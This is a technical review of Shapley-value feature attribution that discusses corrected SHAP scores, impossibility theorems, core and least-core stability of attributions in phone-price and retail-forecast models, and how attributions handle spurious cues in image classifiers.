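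The paper proves that misleading cases of this kind exist for any number of features above two or three, so they aren't limited to tiny examples. It doesn't establish how common they are in models that people actually train.

The switch's positive score correctly measures how the switch moves the average output. Unless we already know that all three sensors are on, learning that the switch is on doubles the probability that the alarm sounds. But the score is a poor explanation of why the alarm is silent.

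### Corrected SHAP scores

The main reply comes from the critics themselves. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the problem to the value function rather than the Shapley value. Its example is a tree with two yes-or-no features. The tree outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 or 3/2, depending on x₂. At (1, 1) the first feature alone fixes the output, yet its Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 1/4. As with light in the office, the first feature's contributions cancel, because it raises the average output by 1/4 if it is added first and lowers it by 1/4 if it is added second.

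They replace the average output with a test of sufficiency, where v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values of the tree become 1 and 0. They prove that, in general, a feature's score under this test is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also no longer depend on the numbers assigned to the classes, which suits classes with no natural order.

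The corrected scores are NP-hard to compute, even for some families of classifiers whose ordinary scores take polynomial time. A variant that takes less computation defines v(S) as the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in S are fixed, then runs existing SHAP software on that function. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the variant never did. This is weak evidence, since the trees came from the group's own collection of counterexamples and the variant has no theoretical guarantee.

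Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, also argue for keeping Shapley values under a new definition. The latest overview, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva's *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), still recommends corrected scores and covers practical ways to compute them. It also describes a worse failure of the ordinary scores, in which the only relevant feature in a three-feature tree scores 0 while an irrelevant one scores −0.5.

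Corrected scores can still be unstable. One example is the classifier that outputs x₂ or x₃ depending on x₁, at the input (1, 1, 1). The output is 1, and fixing either x₁ and x₂ or x₂ and x₃ is enough to guarantee it. This is the glove market again, with x₂ as the only left glove. The corrected scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so x₁ and x₂ together receive 5/6, although they are worth 1.

Corrected scores are in the core only if the prediction has exactly one minimal sufficient set. If there are two, some feature belongs to one but not the other. The remaining features guarantee the prediction without it, so a core division must give them the full value and this feature nothing. But this feature is relevant, so its corrected score is positive.

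This refutes ordinary SHAP only if relevance is the right standard, which is debatable. Relevance is all or nothing, so a feature counts as relevant even if it matters for only one very unlikely combination of the other features. Sufficiency must likewise hold even for inputs that may never occur. That strictness is useful for a safety check, but it could easily emphasize the wrong features for a loan applicant who wants to know what mattered most.

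### One attribution for any local behaviour

A positive attribution does not guarantee that increasing the feature would increase the output, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail completely for every method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

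Suppose, for example, that a model has one feature, with input 1 and baseline 0, and that f(x) = x near the input. If f(0) = 0, the attribution is 1 − 0 = 1. If the model bends farther from the input so that f(0) = 3, the attribution is 1 − 3 = −2, though nothing has changed near the input. A model that falls near the input, where f(x) = 2 − x, also gets an attribution of 1 if f(0) = 0.

The general theorem fixes an input, a feature and any behaviour of the model as that feature varies within a chosen range around its current value. For every possible number, some model behaves that way and has that number as the feature's attribution. This needs two assumptions:

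- The baseline includes some values of the feature outside the chosen range.
- The class of models is rich enough to continue the local behaviour with different straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are, and linear models are not.

Therefore, no test based only on the attribution can beat random guessing in the worst case. If a test correctly recognises rising models with probability p, it correctly recognises some falling model with probability at most 1 − p.

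The one-feature example has no interactions, so its game is additive and the attribution is in the core. The attribution still does not show whether to increase or decrease the feature, so coalitional stability does not prevent this failure.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can mislead outside the worst case over all possible models. They prove that for a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but they did no better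 than chance on images.

Those experiments suggest that the result matters in practice, at least for this use of attributions. They don't count against using Shapley values to divide up the difference between a prediction and a baseline, which is a different task. Switching to another method with the same axioms is unlikely to help, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) finds that such methods tend to produce similar attributions. If the baseline were inside the range of interest, the theorem would no longer apply, but that alone would not make the attribution reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what you want to know, then running the model repeatedly with the feature changed and looking at the outputs.

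Direct queries describe one trained model, and another equally accurate model may rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can stay the same across equally good models, describe each one faithfully, and order every pair of features. If one model relies more on the first of two features and another relies more on the second, a ranking must change with the model, misdescribe one of them, or leave the pair unranked.

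## How far from stable are the attributions of fitted models?

Checking whether a Shapley attribution is stable requires the values of the coalitions as well as the Shapley values. Delbianco and Tohmé checked two fitted models and got opposite results. A linear model of phone prices has a supermodular game, so its Shapley attribution is stable. A boosted-tree forecaster of retail orders has a game with an empty core, and every way of dividing the credit gives some group of features less than the group's own value, by at least 61% of the total credit. Very few other measurements of this kind exist.

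### Stability bands

Both cases split the variance of the model's predictions among the features, using the game that holds absent features at a baseline. Dividing every value by v(N) turns the attributions into shares that add up to 1. A feature's share can be negative if its variation offsets that of other features.

If the core is empty, every division leaves at least one coalition with a positive excess. The least core contains the divisions that make the largest excess as small as possible, and the least-core value ε* is the size of that excess. This excludes the full set, whose excess is always zero. If ε* is above zero, the core is empty.

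A feature's stability band is the range of shares it can receive in the core. When the core is empty, Delbianco and Tohmé use the least core instead. Every allocation in the least core then leaves some coalition short by ε*, so a narrow band does not mean the attribution is stable. Two linear programs, each with one constraint per coalition, find the ends of each band.

Delbianco and Tohmé mark one point in each band, the feature's share in the prenucleolus. The prenucleolus is the only division that minimises the largest excess, then the next largest, and so on, with negative shares allowed. It always lies in the least core, and in the core if there is one.

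### When features interact only in pairs

The variance game of a linear model has dividends only for single features and pairs. Delbianco and Tohmé prove that the Shapley value of any such game is its prenucleolus, whatever the signs of the dividends. They also give an exact test for whether the core is empty.

In the test, each feature is a point, and a line joins each pair of points, with the pair's dividend as its weight. A cut splits the points into two groups, and its weight is the sum of the weights on the lines between the groups. The core is non-empty exactly when no cut has a negative weight.

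Suppose three features are each worth 1 alone, and the pairwise dividends are 3 for features 1 and 2, 2 for features 1 and 3, and either −1 or −3 for features 2 and 3.

| Cut | Weight if d(23) = −1 | Weight if d(23) = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 against 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Feature 2 against 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Feature 3 against 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 |

Neither game is supermodular, because both have a negative interaction. But the first has a non-empty core, which contains its Shapley value of (3.5, 2, 1.5). In the second game, feature 3 alone is worth 1 and features 1 and 2 together are worth 5, but all three are worth only 5, so the core is empty. The Shapley value is (3.5, 1, 0.5), which gives feature 3 0.5 less than it is worth alone, and features 1 and 2 together 0.5 less than they are worth as a pair.

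The proof uses the fact that the Shapley value splits each pair's dividend in half. A group S therefore receives all the dividends within it plus half the weight c(S) of the cut around it, so its excess is −c(S)/2. The features outside S, as a group, have the same cut and therefore the same excess.

In any other division, the excesses of S and its complement add up to −c(S), so at least one of them is −c(S)/2 or more. For the cut with the smallest weight, this means that no division has a smaller largest excess than the Shapley value. Hence ε* is minus half the smallest cut weight, and if the Shapley value is outside the core, the core is empty. The Shapley value is also the prenucleolus, because moving credit into one group lowers its excess but raises its complement's, which was equally high.

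The bands are also symmetric around the Shapley value. Reflecting a division through that value swaps each group's excess with that of its complement, so the reflection of a core division is also a core division.

The theorem covers only pairwise interactions. With three-way interactions, the Shapley value can lie outside the core even when the core is nonempty. In the glove market, the full group of three has a dividend of −1, and the core contains only the division that gives the whole dollar to L. The prenucleolus must be that division too, but the Shapley value gives L only two-thirds of the dollar.

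The theorem also limits the popular shortcut of approximating a complicated game by one with only single-feature and pairwise terms, which analysts often use. Whatever the original game was like, the prenucleolus of the approximation is the approximation's own Shapley value. And if some weights are negative, even the smallest cut is hard to find in general, because the problem includes finding the largest cut in a network, which is known to be hard.

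### Phone prices

The phone data give the price in Indian rupees and seven characteristics for each of 807 phone models. Delbianco and Tohmé fitted a linear model of log price by LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors. The fitted model explains about two-thirds of the variation in cross-validation. It drops memory (RAM) and screen size, so their shares are zero.

All the pairwise dividends are non-negative, so the game is supermodular. This holds for the cameras even though the model predicts a lower price for a phone with better cameras, other things being equal, because phones with better cameras in this sample tend to have lower ratings, less storage and smaller batteries. The two minus signs cancel, so the cameras' contributions rise and fall with those of the other features.

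| Feature | Worth alone | Shapley value | Stability band | Rescaled mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 0.300 | 0.466 | 0.300 to 0.633 | 0.425 |
| Storage | 0.160 | 0.300 | 0.160 to 0.439 | 0.259 |
| Battery | 0.059 | 0.163 | 0.059 to 0.267 | 0.172 |
| Main camera | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.045 to 0.089 | 0.126 |
| Front camera | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 to 0.007 | 0.019 |

The Shapley value of this game is at the centre of every band. The last column shows the average absolute SHAP value of each feature over the sample, as in a standard SHAP importance chart, but rescaled to add up to 1. The main camera gets 0.126, well above the top of its band, and the front camera's share is also too high. Rating, storage and battery are together worth 0.905 but receive only 0.856, an excess of about 0.05. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction, does slightly worse,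 with an excess of 0.073.

Delbianco and Tohmé conclude that the usual SHAP and LIME explanations of this model "are not stable", which is true only if we read them as divisions of the variance. With marginal removal, a feature's SHAP value for one phone in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. The game for that phone is additive, so its SHAP values are in the core. Averaging the absolute SHAP values across phones measures how large a feature's contribution typically is. Unlike variance, this average ignores whether the contributions of different features move together, and it gives less weight to large contributions.

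The phone study is a good reason not to read the bars of a SHAP importance chart as shares of the variation in predictions. It isn't evidence that Shapley values are unstable, since the Shapley value of the variance game passes every test. The usual check on explanations, which deletes features in order of importance and measures how the prediction changes, can't detect the difference because all the methods rank the phone features in the same order and so get the same score.

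Delbianco and Tohmé add a second test from bargaining theory. A player has an objection to another player's share if some coalition that includes the first player but not the second can give all its members more than they now get. The objection is justified if no coalition that includes the second player but not the first can match those offers and keep its remaining members at their present shares. Rating, storage and battery support a justified objection to the main camera's SHAP share.

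In a supermodular game, the divisions that face no justified objection are exactly those in the core, so testing for justified objections adds nothing to checking the excesses. In other games the test is much more lenient. The prenucleolus always passes it, even when the core is empty and some coalition receives far less than its value.

### A quick certificate

Finding the largest excess normally requires checking all 2ⁿ coalitions. Delbianco and Tohmé give a faster method for games in which no group of two or more features has a negative dividend. They treat each group's dividend d(T) as the income from a project that needs all the features in T. Selecting feature i earns its own dividend d({i}) and costs its credit x_i. The total profit from selecting a set of features S and their projects is v(S) − x(S), so the most profitable selection is the coalition with the largest excess.

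With the SHAP shares of the phone model, including rating, storage and battery lowers the excess by 0.125, 0.099 and 0.113, or 0.337 in total. The three pairs among them raise it by 0.186, 0.120 and 0.080, or 0.386 in total. The resulting excess of 0.049 matches the reported 0.050 apart from rounding.

Project selection is an old problem in operations research, and a minimum cut solves it. The network has a source, a sink, and a node for every feature and every project. The source connects to each node that earns money, with a capacity equal to the earnings, and each node that loses money connects to the sink, with a capacity equal to the loss. Links of unlimited capacity run from each project to the features it needs, so no finite cut can keep a project and drop one of those features.

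The capacity of the minimum cut between source and sink is the sum of the gains forgone and the losses accepted. Subtracting it from the sum of all gains gives the largest excess, and the features still connected to the source form a coalition with that excess. If the largest excess is zero, the attribution is in the core.

The condition on dividends is stricter than supermodularity. The earlier game in which every pair is worth 4 and all three features are worth 10 is supermodular, but its three-way dividend is −2, so this network doesn't fit that game. General algorithms for submodular functions can still find the largest excess in polynomial time, though they are slower.

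### Refitting the phone model

Delbianco and Tohmé refitted the phone model on 50 bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the original phones. The core was non-empty in only 42% of them. In the others, LASSO sometimes kept memory or screen size with a tiny coefficient of the "wrong" sign, which created small negative interactions. By the cut test, a single such feature makes the core empty if its interactions with all the other features add up to less than zero, because the cut around it then has a negative weight.

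But the shortfalls were tiny, with a median ε* of 0.0008 of the variance and a maximum of 0.014. The attributions varied moderately. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a feature's share were 0.05 apart on average, about the same as for the SHAP shares.

Exact convexity failed in more than half the samples, so Delbianco and Tohmé would be more accurate to call near-convexity, rather than convexity, "robust in practice" on this evidence. This is a good reason to report ε* instead of a yes or no, since models with ε* of 0.0008 and 0.6 both have empty cores, but only the second has a serious problem.

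About a quarter of the refitted shares fell outside the bands of the original model, which take no account of sampling error.

### Retail orders

The second model forecasts the quantity in an order from 15 features, including price, cost, store, product and delivery times. Delbianco and Tohmé trained 300 decision trees on the first 70% of 7,991 orders and computed the value of each of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 coalitions on 500 later orders.

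The model has no predictive skill on new data. Its R² is 0.274 on the training orders but −0.033 on the later ones, slightly worse than always predicting the average. Its attributions describe how the model spreads out its forecasts and are not evidence of what drives orders.

The core is empty, with ε* = 0.608. The reason is clear from the dividends, without linear programming. A core division would have to split v(N) so that each feature gets at least its own value, but the values of the 15 single features add up to 2.39 times v(N). The features offset one another when they vary together, so the pairwise dividends add up to −2.31.

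Of the dividends for groups of two or more features, 25.7% are negative. That may sound modest, but nearly a third of these dividends must be zero, because each tree tests at most four features on the way to a forecast and a variance multiplies forecasts in twos, so no dividend involves more than eight features. The sizes are more informative. Among pairs, the negative dividends add up to nearly five times as much as the positive ones. Interactions among three, four and five features are also large, so the pairwise theorem does not apply, and the Shapley value lies outside the least-core band for six of the 15 features:

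| Feature | Shapley value | Least-core band | Prenucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 0.322 | 0.395 to 0.496 | 0.434 |
| Unit price | 0.093 | 0.135 to 0.183 | 0.169 |
| Margin | −0.011 | −0.296 to −0.104 | −0.197 |
| Product | 0.073 | 0.075 to 0.079 | 0.077 |
| Shipping lead time | 0.012 | −0.050 to 0.007 | −0.020 |
| Delivery lead time | 0.027 | −0.018 to 0.003 | −0.008 |

The Shapley value and the prenucleolus differ most on margin. Margin's Shapley value is close to zero, which suggests that the feature hardly matters, but the prenucleolus gives it a clearly negative share because its variation offsets that of cost and price.

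Under the Shapley value, the coalition of store, product, discount, unit cost and sales channel has the largest shortfall, 0.790. No division could reduce the largest shortfall below 0.608, so most of the instability comes from the game, and the choice of the Shapley value adds the other 0.182. Rescaled SHAP importances are less stable, with a largest shortfall of 1.036.

In a deletion test on 150 orders, ranking the features by the prenucleolus changed the forecasts most, scoring 0.412, compared with 0.390 for SHAP importances, 0.380 for the Shapley value and 0.325 for a random order. The differences are small and come from a single model that has no forecasting skill.

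The removal method may also account for some of the instability. Unit price, unit cost and margin are linearly dependent, but the game varies unit cost while holding the other two at their averages, which produces orders that could not exist. The large values of some coalitions may come from how the trees happen to behave on such inputs. Delbianco and Tohmé point out that conditional expectations would give a different game, but they did not compute it.

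### Certifying the wrong game

With more than about 20 features, computing the value of every coalition is impractical, so analysts fit a simpler surrogate game to a sample of coalitions. Delbianco and Tohmé tested this approach on the retail forecaster, where they knew the exact answer. They fitted surrogates to 2,000 coalitions and checked them on the other 30,766.

| Surrogate | Terms kept | R² on other coalitions | Largest error in the prenucleolus |
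|---|---|---|---|
| Up to pairs | 119 | 0.898 | 0.184 |
| Up to triples | 239 | 0.996 | 0.038 |
| Up to triples | 498 | 0.997 | 0.018 |

The pairwise surrogate has a respectable R², but its prenucleolus is no closer to the exact one than the Shapley value is. Adding more pairwise terms doesn't help, as the theorem predicts, but adding three-way terms does, so the order of the interactions matters more here than their number.

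If the surrogate is allowed only non-negative interactions, its game is supermodular, its core is never empty, and the minimum-cut certificate always applies. Delbianco and Tohmé fitted such surrogates with pairs and with triples, under two penalty strengths. Each time, the fit removed every interaction and kept only the 15 single-feature terms, and R² fell to 0.32.

The resulting attribution passed the certificate with a largest excess of practically zero. In the real game, the same attribution gives a coalition about 0.715 less than its value. The certificate is correct for the surrogate but does not apply to the forecaster.

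The certified attribution is closer to stable than the exact Shapley value. Its largest excess is below the Shapley value's 0.790, and only about 40 coalitions have an excess above ε*, compared with 872 for the Shapley value. An analyst who reported it would have chosen a tolerable division but badly misstated how stable it was.

### Other measurements

Tripathi and colleagues checked 14 public classification datasets. Only one, which had three features, gave a supermodular game, and the Shapley value was in the core for three of the datasets. They refit a linear classifier for every set of features and measured the reduction in training error, so their results describe how much the features in a dataset overlap rather than the attributions of one fixed model.

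They also list several cores as non-empty, but by their own figures two of these are empty. In the Titanic data, the second feature alone reduces the error by 0.0056 and the third alone by 0.1977, but all three features together reduce it by only 0.1977, so no division can satisfy both. In the Thyroid data, satisfying every coalition would require a total of at least 0.507, but there is only 0.374 to divide.

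These shortfalls vary in size as much as they did in the bootstrap. Satisfying every coalition would take about 35% more than the available total for Thyroid, 3% more for Titanic and 1.4% more for Pima, a diabetes dataset. Tripathi and colleagues correctly report that Pima's core is empty.

In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured positive and negative interactions in several image classifiers and a language model. They split the output into AND terms, which count only if all of a group's features are present, and OR terms, which count if at least one is. The signs of these terms don't show whether features are complements, because a positive OR term makes its features substitutes. The image experiments used ten patches per picture, which gives only 1,024 coalitions, so the same model outputs would be enough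 to test each core exactly.

Their main finding was that the networks mostly learned interactions among few features during normal training, and that once they began to overfit, the new interactions mostly involved medium-sized groups. The retail model fits its training data much better than later orders and has large interactions among three to five features. If trees behave like these networks, a forecaster that had learned patterns that also hold for later orders might have a more stable attribution. Nobody appears to have tested this.

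*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes experiments that switch off internal features of a model trained on gene activity in cells. Switching off features from the same biological pathway together had less effect than their separate effects would suggest, with average ratios of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. This may be evidence of positive interactions, although the paper describes it as redundancy without synergy, which sounds like direct evidence of negative ones.

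However, the experiments remove features from the complete model, which reverses the usual reading of the ratio. If two features are both needed, removing one destroys the output and removing the other changes nothing more, so the joint effect is half the sum of the separate effects. If either feature is enough, removing one does nothing and removing both destroys the output. When the effects are changes in a single score, a ratio below 1 therefore means a positive interaction in the coalition game. The players are also internal features rather than inputs, so the result doesn't carry over to ordinary attributions.

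No one has counted empty cores for image classifiers. Nagarajan and colleagues experimented on natural images but kept only regions that raised the score in some contexts and lowered it in others, so the results can't show how common such regions are. Thies and colleagues estimated interactions on 54 datasets, but their benchmark measures the accuracy of the estimates, not how many interactions are negative.

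The shortage is surprising, because showing that a core is empty can take very few model runs. If the values of a group of features and its complement add up to more than the value of the full set, the core is empty and ε* is at least half the difference. For a single prediction with a fixed baseline, this test needs four model outputs, for the full input, the baseline and each of the two groups. Proving that a core is non-empty is much harder, since any unchecked coalition could receive less than its value.

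## What happens when a model relies on a misleading cue?

The value of a misleading cue alone plus the value of the rest of the input alone can exceed the value of the whole input, which leaves the core empty. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate a red marker with dogs, and we explain its cat score for a cat photo that contains the marker. The marker may raise the score a little when most of the cat is hidden and lower it when the whole cat is visible. The Shapley value averages over both situations and can give the marker positive credit.

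Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the least core is better at exposing misleading cues. They prove a correct bound, but it guarantees a difference only for cues that help in more than about half of all context sizes. Their experiments don't test the bound directly.

### How classifiers pick up cues

A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, including cues that merely accompany a class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. The markers predicted pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Researchers call such cues shortcuts or spurious features. Relying on them is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the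 sums.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem with 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. On new photos with the same mix, the networks scored a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time. When the watermark was equally common on both animals, this fell to 79%. Networks trained on photos with the watermark split evenly between cats and dogs reached 89%.

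Models rely on such cues partly because they are easy to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses small networks learning a rule like the earlier one with two coin flips, where neither flip alone helps predict the answer, but both together determine it. When a spurious feature also correlates linearly with the answer, an amount of data that would otherwise be enough to learn this rule no longer is. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut is easier to learn the more strongly it correlates with the correct label.

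### Cues that lower the score

Let D be a feature or group of features, and let C be everything else in the input. Nagarajan and colleagues call D a contextual distractor of strength γ > 0 if

v(N) − v(C) ≤ −γ.

Adding D to the rest of the image therefore lowers the score being explained by at least γ, though the predicted label may stay the same. When less of the rest is present, D may have any effect on the score. Kera and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, which only requires D to lower the score by γ in some context, not necessarily with all the rest of the image present.

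Whether a cue is a distractor depends on which class we explain. The red marker lowers the cat score but raises the dog score, so it is not a distractor when we explain the dog score. The definition therefore misses many of the most worrying cases. If a hospital's marker raises the pneumonia score of an X-ray, it isn't a distractor for that score, however heavily the detector relies on it.

A distractor also does not have to be spurious. In the earlier loan model, the default on record is a contextual distractor because it lowers the score from 1 to 0, but a lender has good reason to consider it.

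### A ceiling on the distractor's credit

A least-core division leaves no coalition short by more than ε*, so C receives at least v(C) − ε*. The whole input has only v(N) to divide, which leaves D with

x(D) ≤ v(N) − v(C) + ε* ≤ −γ + ε*.

If ε* is smaller than γ, every least-core division gives the distractor negative credit.

For the Shapley value, treat D as a single player and let m be the number of features in C. Write r_j for D's average marginal contribution over all contexts with j of those features, so that r_m = v(N) − v(C). The Shapley value gives every context size the same weight, and hence φ_D = (r_0 + r_1 + … + r_m)/(m + 1). Subtracting the ceiling gives

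φ_D − x(D) ≥ φ_D − [v(N) − v(C)] − ε*.

The part before ε* is the excess of C under the Shapley value. The theorem therefore means that if the Shapley value gives C, the rest of the image, less than C's own value by more than ε*, then every least-core division gives D less than the Shapley value does.

Nagarajan and colleagues add an assumption that makes the gap easier to predict. They assume that D's average contribution never rises as the context grows, so r_0 ≥ r_1 ≥ … ≥ r_m. Suppose D still adds more than β on average when k other features are present, where k is less than m and β + γ is positive. The Shapley value then exceeds every least-core share by at least δ whenever

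(k + 1)/(m + 1) ≥ (ε* + δ)/(β + γ).

The left side is the proportion of context sizes at which the cue is sure to add more than β on average. The condition is easier to meet when the cue's effect changes sharply from helpful to harmful, and harder when ε* is large.

But ε* cannot be small when the swing is large. D and C are complementary groups, so ε* is at least half of v(D) + v(C) − v(N), which equals (r_0 − r_m)/2 when v(∅) = 0. This is more than (β + γ)/2. The condition can therefore hold only if the left side is above 1/2, so the cue must keep adding more than β until about half of the other features are present.

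If D's contribution falls in equal steps, φ_D is exactly halfway between r_0 and r_m, and the theorem guarantees no gap. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the decline in their experiments as nearly linear, but they plot the decline against the context's score, while the theorem concerns the number of features in the context.

### A game with two distractors

Kera and colleagues give a six-player game that meets the condition. Four useful features add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors add 5 each. A coalition also gets a bonus of 60, but only if it contains all four useful features and neither distractor. Together, the four useful features are worth 40 + 60 = 100. Adding one distractor reduces this to 45, and adding the second raises it to 50.

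A distractor always adds 5, and it removes the bonus of 60 only if it arrives fifth, right after all four useful features. This happens in 4! = 24 of the 720 orders, or one in 30, so the distractor's Shapley value is 5 − 60/30 = 3. Each useful feature completes the bonus in one order out of 60, so its Shapley value is 1 more than its own contribution.

| Player | Own contribution | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
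|---|---|---|---|
| Useful 1 | 6 | 7 | 13.5 |
| Useful 2 | 8 | 9 | 15.5 |
| Useful 3 | 12 | 13 | 19.5 |
| Useful 4 | 14 | 15 | 21.5 |
| Each distractor | 5 | 3 | −10 |
| Largest excess | | 56 | 30 |

The Shapley value gives the four useful features 44 in total, but they are worth 100 on their own, an excess of 56. No division can bring the largest excess below 30. The useful features are worth 100 and the two distractors 10, but all six together are worth only 50, so the two groups' excesses add up to 60 and at least one must be 30 or more. With a largest excess of 30, the distractors can receive at most 50 − 100 + 30 = −20 in total, and every least-core division gives them exactly that. The nucleolus splits the −20 equally, while another least-core division gives one distractor +5 and the other −25, so a distractor's attribution can be positive or negative depending on the division chosen.

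Removing features one at a time would not reveal the problem in this game. Removing either distractor alone lowers the score from 50 to 45, so each looks useful, but removing both raises it from 50 to 100. Only the pair is a contextual distractor under the narrower definition. Under the wider definition, each distractor qualifies alone, because adding it to the useful features lowers the score from 100 to 45.

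The Shapley value's positive sign also depends on how we define the players. If we treat the pair as a single player, it adds 10 when zero to three useful features are present and subtracts 50 when all four are. Its Shapley value is then (4 × 10 − 50)/5 = −2, whereas the two separate values add up to +6. The same could happen when a grid cuts a marker into several patches.

Kera and colleagues also generated 60 larger games of this type. With every coalition available, the Shapley value gave distractors negative credit only 64% of the time, while the least-core division with the smallest sum of squares always did. The Shapley value's credits were too high, but they ranked the distractors perfectly by how much harm they did.

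### The red marker

Nagarajan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on all the dogs, 30% of the cats and none of the birds, then explained the cat score for marked cats that the model classified correctly. They treated each image as a game with its 64 patches as the players. They repeated the experiment with ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier.

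For each model they kept 100 images in which the marker on average raised the cat score in the weakest fifth of the sampled contexts and lowered it in the strongest fifth. For ResNet-50 the average effects were +0.35 and −0.37, and for ViT-B/16 they were +0.92 and −1.33. The credit per marker patch, averaged over the images with at least one patch that the marker covered by 40% or more, was:

| Model | Images | Shapley value | Least core |
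|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80 | 0.419 | −0.221 |

The least core gave the marker less credit in both models, but the credit was negative only in ViT-B/16. In ResNet-50 it was close to zero.

A further test treated the marker as one player and varied how much weight the average gave to large contexts. In ResNet-50, the marker received 0.457 more than under the least core when each other patch was present 20% of the time, but 0.145 less when that rose to 80%. This is decent evidence that the marker's average contribution falls as the context grows. An ordinary weighted average can therefore give the marker less credit than the least core does, if it puts enough weight on nearly complete images.

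### Fire on a stove and a flag on a pole

In the second study, Nagarajan and colleagues looked for distractors in ordinary photos. They used *Salient ImageNet* (2021), a dataset in which crowd workers labelled visual features of ImageNet classes as core or spurious. The team selected features that most of the workers judged not to be part of the main object, and used segmentation models to locate them. They kept a region only if it raised the class score in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones, both on average and in at least 60% of the sampled contexts of each kind. This left 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16, with each image divided into 49 patches.

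In one photo of a stove, adding the fire to a strong context lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was still 3.60, and its least core attribution was 0.85. In a photo of a flagpole, adding the American flag to a strong context lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05. The flag's Shapley value was 3.76, and its least core attribution was 1.77.

The averages follow the same pattern. The controls are 200 regions per model that affected the score but did not pass the sign-reversal test:

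| Model | Regions | Shapley value | Least core | Shapley value higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Controls | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Controls | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

These results are weaker support for the least core than they look, because the study included only regions that showed the reversal, and the test is biased towards finding one. The test ranks contexts by v(T) and then measures v(T ∪ D) − v(T). If masking happens to make v(T) unusually high, changing almost any patches will tend to lower the score, and if v(T) is unusually low, changing them will tend to raise it.

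The least core also fails to show the harm. It gives the flag +1.77 and the average distractor +1.26 or +1.65, so a reader would still conclude that these regions support the class. The least core does overstate their support less than the Shapley value does.

A bigger problem is that the calculation almost certainly left out the constraint the theorem depends on, which comes from the coalition of all patches outside D. The researchers could not include every coalition, so they sampled some by including each patch with probability one half. The coalition the theorem needs would turn up about once in 560 trillion draws with 49 patches, and far more rarely with 64. Without its constraint, D's credit can exceed the theorem's upper bound.

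The gap on natural images must then come from other coalitions or from the rule for choosing one division of credit, which minimises the sum of squared credits. That rule evens credits out, which may partly explain why high scores in the table are reduced and low ones raised. Evening out is probably not the whole explanation, because in ViT-B/16 the controls end up above the distractors.

Even in small simulated games, the minimum-squares rule was worse at finding distractors when Kera and colleagues used only 10% of the coalitions. Its average precision fell from 1.00, a perfect score, to 0.88. The image experiments used a far smaller fraction of the coalitions.

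Even with every constraint in place, a large ε* can make the ceiling useless. If ε* exceeds the distractor's strength γ, the least core may give a harmful region positive credit. Nagarajan and colleagues separately measured the largest excess over 4,096 sampled coalitions for each of 100 ImageNet photos. It averaged 0.69 for the Shapley value and 0.58 for the least core, so most of the instability came from the games, as it did in the retail forecaster. Empty cores also appear to be normal for such classifiers.

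Anyone who already suspects a group can measure its harm without a game-theoretic attribution, by running the model once with the group and once without it. The difference, v(N) − v(C), is −50 in the six-player game, but the least core assigns the group only −20. A least-core attribution would be more useful if it could reveal a group that nobody suspected, but neither image experiment tests this, because in both the researchers located the region before adding up its credit.

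### Finding a cue nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in training images and checked whether explanations revealed them. In one task, a network estimated a child's age group from a hand X-ray, and every X-ray of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. The researchers tested integrated gradients and three other gradient-based attribution methods, but not SHAP.

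The attribution maps highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the network relied on it. But they also assigned it substantial importance in networks that did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence of a problem. On images without the tag, the maps showed no clear sign of a problem with the network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

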